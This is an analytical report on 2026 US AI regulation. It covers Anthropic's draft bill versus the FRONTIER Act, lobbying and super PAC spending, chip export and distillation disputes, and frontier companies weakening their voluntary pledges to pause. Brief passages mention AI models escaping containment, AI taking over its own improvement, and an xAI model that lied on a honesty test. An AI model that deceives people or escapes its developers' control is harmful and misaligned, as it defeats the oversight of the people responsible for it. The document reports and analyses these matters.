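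The licensing system has its own weakness, because nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. But it would give officials some control over who carries out evaluations. Amodei wrote in June that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, yet the draft leaves those standards out. That omission is harder to defend than the court procedure, since Anthropic's framework had at least listed prior court approval as an option.

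The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but the deadlines start at different times. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who found a danger halfway through a long assessment would have to report it within 72 hours of finding it. Under Anthropic's draft, as Reuters describes it, the 72 hours would start only when the assessment was complete.

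**Preemption** is similar in scope in Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft preserves state laws on child safety and civil rights, and Cimino reports that it also preserves whistleblower protection and liability under state common law. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is today. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban and would let state attorneys general sue developers that break the federal rules, but it drops the three-year limit on preemption that was in the June draft.

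The preemption is more serious because the draft gives no one the power to write rules. If its requirements proved too weak, states couldn't add to them in the areas it covers and Commerce couldn't tighten them, so only Congress could act. Hashim thinks this is indefensible for a company that expects such fast progress, and notes that Jack Clark had recently said AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat more adaptable. Commerce could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so it could exempt developers but couldn't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

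Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on some subjects. Hashim praises its security requirements and its provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they protect their models from theft and to report any loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention automated AI research. Anthropic's additions would create more work for every frontier developer, including Anthropic.

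### Was Anthropic protecting itself from regulation?

A company trying to avoid regulation would like most of the draft's weaker provisions. It could choose an undemanding evaluator, it would face no new standards from Commerce, and no state could suspend its models over catastrophic risk. The draft's timing also fits that motive. Hashim argues that after a summer of accidents with AI systems, the public was more worried and stronger state laws were close, so a safety advocate should have asked for more than the FRONTIER Act offered. A weak federal bill could head off stricter laws, much as voluntary promises do in the model of Maxwell and his colleagues.

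The draft fits the theory of raising rivals' costs much less well. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. A company with that aim would want an expensive licence or demanding audits that its competitors could barely afford. The draft's cheap audits by self-certified firms would keep almost nobody out. A law weaker than the bill already in Congress would also be a poor way to disadvantage open-source developers, which some social media users suspected was the plan, according to EconoTimes.

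Critics can't treat strict proposals as evidence that Anthropic wants to exclude competitors and weak ones as evidence that it wants to escape regulation, because then nothing it proposed could count in its favour. The draft supports the second charge because of particular provisions, such as the ban on state suspensions, and because it falls short of what Anthropic had asked for in public.

A wish to avoid regulation doesn't fully explain the draft bill. A company that wanted no federal rules could have let the FRONTIER Act stall in committee, and it had no need to add requirements on security and containment. Those requirements are weak evidence that Anthropic is sacrificing anything, though, because it may already do much of what they demand.

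### Was it protecting itself from the Trump administration?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government won't be able to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim, who quotes this remark, sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz also says the government improvised when it acted against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and damaged relations with American allies by doing so.

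This explains why the draft relies on a judge. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet member appointed by the president shut down Anthropic's main product for weeks before any court could examine the evidence. A company could oppose that out of self-interest, or because it thinks no official should have that power over a private firm. The same fear might explain why the draft doesn't license evaluators, since a hostile administration could revoke the licence of one Anthropic depended on.

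But the FRONTIER Act already addresses part of the problem. It makes the secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft similarly bars other agencies from acting. Fear of the White House can't explain why the draft would also stop California's legislature or a state court from suspending a model. Anthropic had been on fairly good terms with California's legislators, who passed a law it endorsed.

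### Was it a compromise meant to pass?

Cimino gave a more practical explanation, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law unless it also limits regulation, so anyone who wants a federal law has to offer some preemption. Industry also resisted, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. A modest law could protect the public better than a strict bill that fails to pass.

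But Congress already had a compromise bill, the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass. Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, said that advice from researchers and campaigners had improved it since June. The bill offered preemption and attracted three Republicans, even though it didn't ban states from suspending models. It hadn't passed, so Anthropic may have thought that a weaker version stood a better chance, but Cimino didn't name any legislator who had asked for weaker audits or wanted to make it harder to block a model.

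Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic was making a reluctant concession. He accepts that a company circulates the law it is asking for, not its ideal one. But the first text legislators see tends to become the starting point for bargaining, and he thinks Anthropic would settle for terms he now considers unacceptable. Anthropic may have hoped to prevent something stronger, as business groups did with Medicare.

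Anthropic's concessions after the leak help distinguish these explanations. Cimino promised narrower preemption that would give states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold. He offered only further discussion on blocking models, and still defended the requirement to go to court. Anthropic was evidently more willing to give power to the states than to the commerce secretary, which suggests that fear of the administration was a large part of its motive. Its concessions on state power are weaker evidence of conviction, because it made them only after its usual allies had publicly turned against the draft.

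## Who funds the political fight, and what do they stand to gain?

Anthropic showed its draft bill to only a few congressional offices. But companies and investors on both sides of the fight employ hundreds of lobbyists, and AI super PACs spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Most of the large donors own part of a business that AI laws would help or hurt.

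### Investors, chipmakers and officials who oppose regulation

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, buys shares in young companies with money it raises from pension funds, universities and other investors. It profits when those companies go public or are sold at a much higher price, and firms like it usually keep about a fifth of the gain. Many of its startups build products on other companies' AI models, but a16z has also invested in companies that train large models, including OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. A law that spared startups and burdened only the largest developers could therefore cost a16z money, which complicates its claim to speak for small companies.

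Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use to train and run AI models. It gains from almost anything that leads more people to use AI, including free open-weight models, because whoever downloads one still needs chips to run it. A law that slowed the training of large models would reduce its sales, as export controls already have. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimates that federal limits on chip exports to China have cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales, and reports that the company raised its annual lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million. If that budget improved its chance of regaining those sales by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $500 million in sales, about a hundred times what it spent.

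David Sacks had a more direct conflict of interest, because he helped make AI policy while he owned shares in AI companies. He co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures before he joined the White House. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict false. She said he had followed the ethics rules, which required him to sell some kinds of AI investments but not others, and that the job had cost him money. He still stood to profit if the companies he had kept shares in did well under the policies he recommended.

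Opponents of regulation also have arguments that don't depend on what they own. The industry's main argument, as Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, is that 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. A startup that is exempt today may reasonably worry that legislators will lower the threshold next year. Delaying AI development can also hurt people without their knowing it, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped discover.

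The argument about startups is strongest against state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, because those laws can apply to small companies that never train a large model. It is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which largely exempt small developers.

### Anthropic and its backers

Anthropic has far more money at stake than it did when it first asked for regulation. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and it has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

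These commitments give Anthropic two conflicting interests. It needs customers to keep paying for closed models, so it would profit from a law that held back cheap open-weight competitors. It also has to grow very quickly to pay for its computing, so a law that delayed its own releases could seriously damage it. A purely self-interested Anthropic would therefore ask for rules that burden its competitors and resist any rule that could stop its own releases. Its draft federal bill, which made blocking a model difficult, fits that prediction. In June, however, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which fits the prediction poorly.

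Several of Anthropic's backers have mixed interests too. Amazon and Google own shares in the company and also sell it computing power, so both would lose money if regulation slowed the whole industry. Two of its early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, funded research on the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed. Their shares can't have caused their concern about those dangers, but both men can now profit from a company that campaigns on them.

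### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Issue One is a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up the federal lobbying spending that companies disclosed to the government.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
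|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta remained Big Tech's top lobbying spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's spending is lower but growing much faster, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than four times that a year later.

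Other counts of the same quarters give different totals. For the second quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. For the first quarter, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports $2.9 million for Google and $4.4 million for Amazon, which Issue One leaves out. The totals probably differ in part because a large company and its subsidiaries can file separate reports. OpenAI's for-profit company and its nonprofit also filed separately in the second quarter of 2025, reporting $620,000 and $150,000 respectively (Axios, 2025).

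POGO, a government watchdog, found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. Comparing POGO's third-quarter total with Issue One's second-quarter total would misleadingly show a 70 percent rise, most of it due to the difference in method.

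POGO also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants AI regulation, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That overstates the imbalance, because Anthropic asks for regulation and has spent more on lobbying this year than OpenAI or Nvidia. Still, other companies have the largest budgets. Meta alone spent three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter.

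A company's lobbying total also covers more than AI safety. Companies have to list the subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to divide the money among them or say which side they took. According to Axios, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety online, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, and OpenAI's on copyright and cloud computing. Anthropic listed defence procurement and AI in health care beside AI safety standards. It also listed export controls, which could mean the chip controls it supports. But the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic that June and forced its models offline, so some of that lobbying may have been to protect its own business.

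The federal filings also leave out state lobbying, although California, New York and Illinois passed the main AI safety laws. They don't show company spending on advertising or on grants to research groups. Trade associations report separately, and TechNet, which fought the Illinois audits, spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, some of it paid by copyright holders who oppose the AI companies.

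Personal access to officials may matter more than this spending. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all advised the administration on AI policy. In mid-2025, Axios reported that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less on lobbying than other technology giants.

### Two networks of super PACs

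Leading the Future is the larger of the two main political networks focused on AI. It began in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

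| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($40 million, to an affiliated nonprofit), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Stated aim | One national AI law, with Congress in the lead | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest target | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

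Earle (2026), in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, describes Anthropic's $40 million as a gift to a super PAC and counts two payments of $20 million to Public First Action, the second in late July. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, calls the recipient a nonprofit and says that Anthropic barred it from using the money on elections. The difference between a gift to a super PAC and a restricted gift to a nonprofit matters legally but may make little practical difference, because an organisation that receives $20 million for educating the public can use its other donations for campaigns. Earle also reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting Bores.

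Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $50 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they count different things. Stan's figure of $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and covers AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge's total of $50.7 million covers only the two main networks' spending in the primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million for crypto and AI together, but about $170 million of that came from crypto groups. The remaining $80 million or so agrees with the tracker's figure.

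Quartz (2026) reported in July that donors had committed at least $265 million through AI super PACs. Commitments include pledges and unspent cash, and some of the money goes to groups outside the two networks. Issue One (2025) mentions two such groups that Meta set up with a pledge of "tens of millions of dollars". Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts $517 million, but that total covers corporations in every industry.

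Outside groups spent almost $4 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), and AI groups' $79 million was only about 2 percent of that. Their influence depended on concentrating the money where it would frighten or reward particular politicians.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, Leading the Future set out to defeat him in the Democratic primary. Bores warned that the attack would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported him. A week before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him, and those groups had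 spent more than $10 million for him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had promised another $3.5 million.

Stan reports that the two sides had spent over $8.1 million and about $15 million by the end. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, perhaps because he counts fewer allied groups. By his figures, this contest accounted for 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

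Bores lost on 23 June, although his supporters in the AI industry had outspent his opponents there by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Several other candidates ran too, so it's hard to know how much the advertising mattered. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But Leading the Future may still have discouraged a legislator in another state from pursuing an AI bill.

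The contest is also a rough test of whether investors oppose AI laws on principle. The final RAISE Act spares most startups, yet Andreessen and Horowitz were among the biggest donors to the network that attacked its co-author, which is consistent with a general objection to state AI laws. But their firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the law covers large developers like those, so they may have had a financial motive.

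### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October, it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, Bot Mutiny reports. Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign-finance observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

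Leading the Future finished by spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing a candidate who is sure to win can earn the winner's goodwill, even though it can't change the result. White describes crypto groups also backing safe candidates, partly to reward loyal politicians and partly to inflate their own success rates. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

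In November, the AI groups' candidate lost the competitive race on which they had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

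That claim goes too far, because most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their close races in an election that was bad for Republicans generally. PaidForPolitics found that the party's main Senate super PAC had put only 3 percent of its money behind winners, while the Democrats' equivalent had backed only winners. The data centre votes are better evidence that the public dislikes the AI industry's expansion, though people may oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or noise and have no opinion about safety laws. Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

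### Chip exports and distillation

American companies disagree about whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China and about how far the law should restrict distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs). Each side has money at stake in both disputes.

| Group | If China can buy more chips | If the law restricts distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells far more chips | May sell fewer, if open-weight models become scarcer |
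| Anthropic, OpenAI and other closed-model companies | Face stronger Chinese competitors | Become harder to copy cheaply |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Can train better models | Lose a cheap source of training data |
| American open-weight developers | Face stronger Chinese competitors | Lose the same data, but gain if only Chinese models disappear |

Nvidia argues that export controls mainly help Huawei, its Chinese competitor. It says that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and the United States will lose both the sales and its influence. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power is what holds Chinese developers back, and that an authoritarian government shouldn't get help building powerful AI. Each company stands to gain billions if its argument prevails. Controls also leave more chips for American buyers, including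 Anthropic.

The administration moved toward Nvidia's position. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the company sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed. In return, the government would receive a quarter of the revenue, giving it a financial interest in the sales as well.

Both sides also use the threat from China selectively. Sacks warned that safety approvals would handicap America against China, but he supported selling China chips. Anthropic wants to protect America's lead by withholding chips, but it also asks for tests that could delay American models. Neither position is necessarily contradictory. Sacks could say that China will remain weaker if it depends on American chips, and Anthropic could say that a larger lead gives American developers time to test. The disagreement depends largely on how soon Chinese manufacturers could make good enough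 chips in large numbers, which can't be determined from either side's motives.

Some evidence counts against a purely commercial reading of Anthropic's position. Senators Cotton and Hawley want the same chip controls and don't compete with Chinese AI companies. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, yet Amodei went on criticising Nvidia's chip sales to China. He took some risk in antagonising an investor and supplier, though Nvidia has good reason to keep such a large customer.

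Closed-model companies have a more ordinary grievance about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents each, those exchanges would have cost about $800,000. A competitor would still have to do the other work of training a model, but the exchanges could save it a great deal of research. If copying is that cheap, companies have less reason to pay for the original research, which is the usual argument for patents.

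How much a limit on distillation protects the public depends on what it forbids. Closing fraudulent accounts is ordinary fraud prevention. Letting companies warn one another about offenders, as Anthropic's framework proposes, goes somewhat further but still leaves customers free to choose any model. Banning models that distillation helped to create would remove cheap alternatives from the market, and Lambert's accusation of regulatory capture is most convincing when applied to such a ban. Anthropic answers that a copied model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That is a real concern for the most capable models but a poor reason to restrict weaker ones.

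Closed-model companies also guard their own outputs more strictly than they respected other people's writing. AI developers have argued in court that they may train on published books without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated copies. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both forbidden customers, in their terms of service, to use model outputs to develop competing models. Those terms apply to an honest American startup as well as to a Chinese company with fake accounts. National security can't explain a rule that broad, so its purpose is probably commercial.

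### Reading motives from donations

A large donation shows that the donor cares about the outcome, and comparing it with the donor's likely profit can sometimes show a little more. Suppose a venture firm owns $15 billion of AI shares, its partners keep a fifth of any gain, and they donate $50 million for a 10 percent chance of defeating a law. The $50 million matches what Andreessen and Horowitz gave together, but the other numbers are invented. The donation would pay for itself only if the law threatened to reduce the shares' value by at least $2.5 billion, or about 17 percent.

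The state safety laws passed so far could hardly do that, since they mainly require documents and carry small fines. Other investors would also benefit from a law's defeat without paying anything. So Andreessen and Horowitz probably fear much harsher laws or care about more than their firm's returns, and Andreessen's essays suggest both.

Anthropic's $40 million is weaker evidence of its motives, because it equals about five hours of the company's third-quarter revenue. Almost any commercial advantage would justify spending that much, and so would a modest amount of conviction. Its lobbying budget is weak evidence for the same reason, since even the record set in the second quarter was less than $2 million, far too little to be a costly signal from a company of its size.

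Donations that conflict with the donor's own investments are more informative. Joe Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic, so he would gain if regulation secured the company's dominance, as its critics say it will. Yet Brown and colleagues list him among the donors to Leading the Future, which fights the state laws that Anthropic supports. He also co-founded Palantir and owns shares in many other technology companies, and those holdings may well be worth more to him. But his Anthropic shares at least give him a reason not to fund the group.

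## Have companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Keeping a safety promise can cost a large AI company much more than a political donation, because the company may have to delay a model that would earn billions. Since 2023 the biggest developers have done many of the cheaper things they promised, such as publishing what their models can do. But at least four of them have weakened or dropped promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

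### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises, so university researchers tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

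The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. One promise, about research on harm to society, became four indicators covering trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. The researchers collected what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

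OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average across all 16 companies was 53 percent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety. The other ten averaged 41 percent.

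Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically.

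These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so and received no credit. Security teams also have good reason not to describe their defences. But a company could also earn a point for a good practice even if something else it did undermined that practice. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Some promises were also so vague ("advancing privacy") that almost any company could say it had kept them.

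A high score also can't show that the promise made a difference, since OpenAI would probably have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that many companies failed to show they had kept their promises, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke them.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a yes-or-no checklist. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Much of the evidence was public, and the rest came from a survey that five of the companies completed. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

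| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

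"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers called even the best efforts "entirely inadequate".

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This is its most important finding for the question of motive. According to the Future of Life Institute, some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

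The institute has taken a side in this debate. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, it has long wanted aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. They include Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, the group whose lawyer attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the ranking penalises open-weight developers, because businesses that use their models can add their own safeguards.

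A reviewer who thought human extinction unlikely might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

### How the companies rewrote their policies

**Anthropic** published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It ranked models by how dangerous they were and required stronger precautions at each higher level. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic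 harm without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports that outsiders review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that structure.

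Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous delay. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, finds this reason more revealing. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

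In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. So Anthropic may have stayed within the text of its policy and still broken a promise that its staff made in conversation. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

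**OpenAI** published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company committed to releasing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to stop developing a model if that risk was "critical". In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argues that its own restraint protects people less once an equally dangerous model is available.

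In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangers. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including limits on the use of its products in political campaigns.

**Google DeepMind** said in May 2024 that it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's security measures benefit society much less if the rest of the field doesn't take similar measures. Google DeepMind has also strengthened its framework by covering manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company.

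**Meta** promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical and couldn't reduce. But it defined a critical model as one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the pledge might not apply to a model if a competitor's could do the same damage. The index credits Meta for later adding detail about how it identifies risks, and provisions on loss of control, even though Meta weakened its pledge to pause.

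**xAI** was late to publish a policy. According to Gallagher, its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version came out six months after the deadline xAI had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. That version had an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

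OpenAI's argument for a clause about competitors is sound for some dangers. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone carry out a cyberattack, criminals will use that one, and safeguards on a second model will prevent few attacks. The argument is much weaker for models that might escape their developer's control, because each one adds a new danger. Clauses like this also make each company's policy depend on the least careful developer, because if that developer releases a dangerous model, all the others can relax their rules without technically breaking a promise.

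### Rules that companies interpret for themselves

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to safety policies and possible violations of them. Several of its complaints concern rules that stayed in force but that companies interpreted narrowly.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cyberattacks. Gallagher reads the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring any model with that classification to have safeguards in case the model itself misbehaves. OpenAI admitted deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI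 safety researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Google promises new safety evaluations whenever an update makes a model materially better. In the same month, it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then said that Google had run more tests and that these confirmed the update was safe. When Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that the update had been running on this new model. If so, users had a more capable model for seven days before Google published a safety report on it.

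Gallagher is most critical of how Anthropic responded to California's SB 53. Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework that the law makes binding. Instead, it wrote a thinner document that sets out levels of risk without requiring particular safeguards at each one, so the detailed policy stayed voluntary. A company's lawyers would probably recommend this whatever its leaders believed about AI, but it does suggest that Anthropic was less willing to commit itself when someone else could enforce the promise.

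### Anthropic's reports on its own acceleration

Anthropic's risk reports were supposed to make up for some of what it gave up in February. Among other things, they cover how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, because AI that quickly improves its successors could leave people little time to notice a problem. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which the company meets when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the gain.

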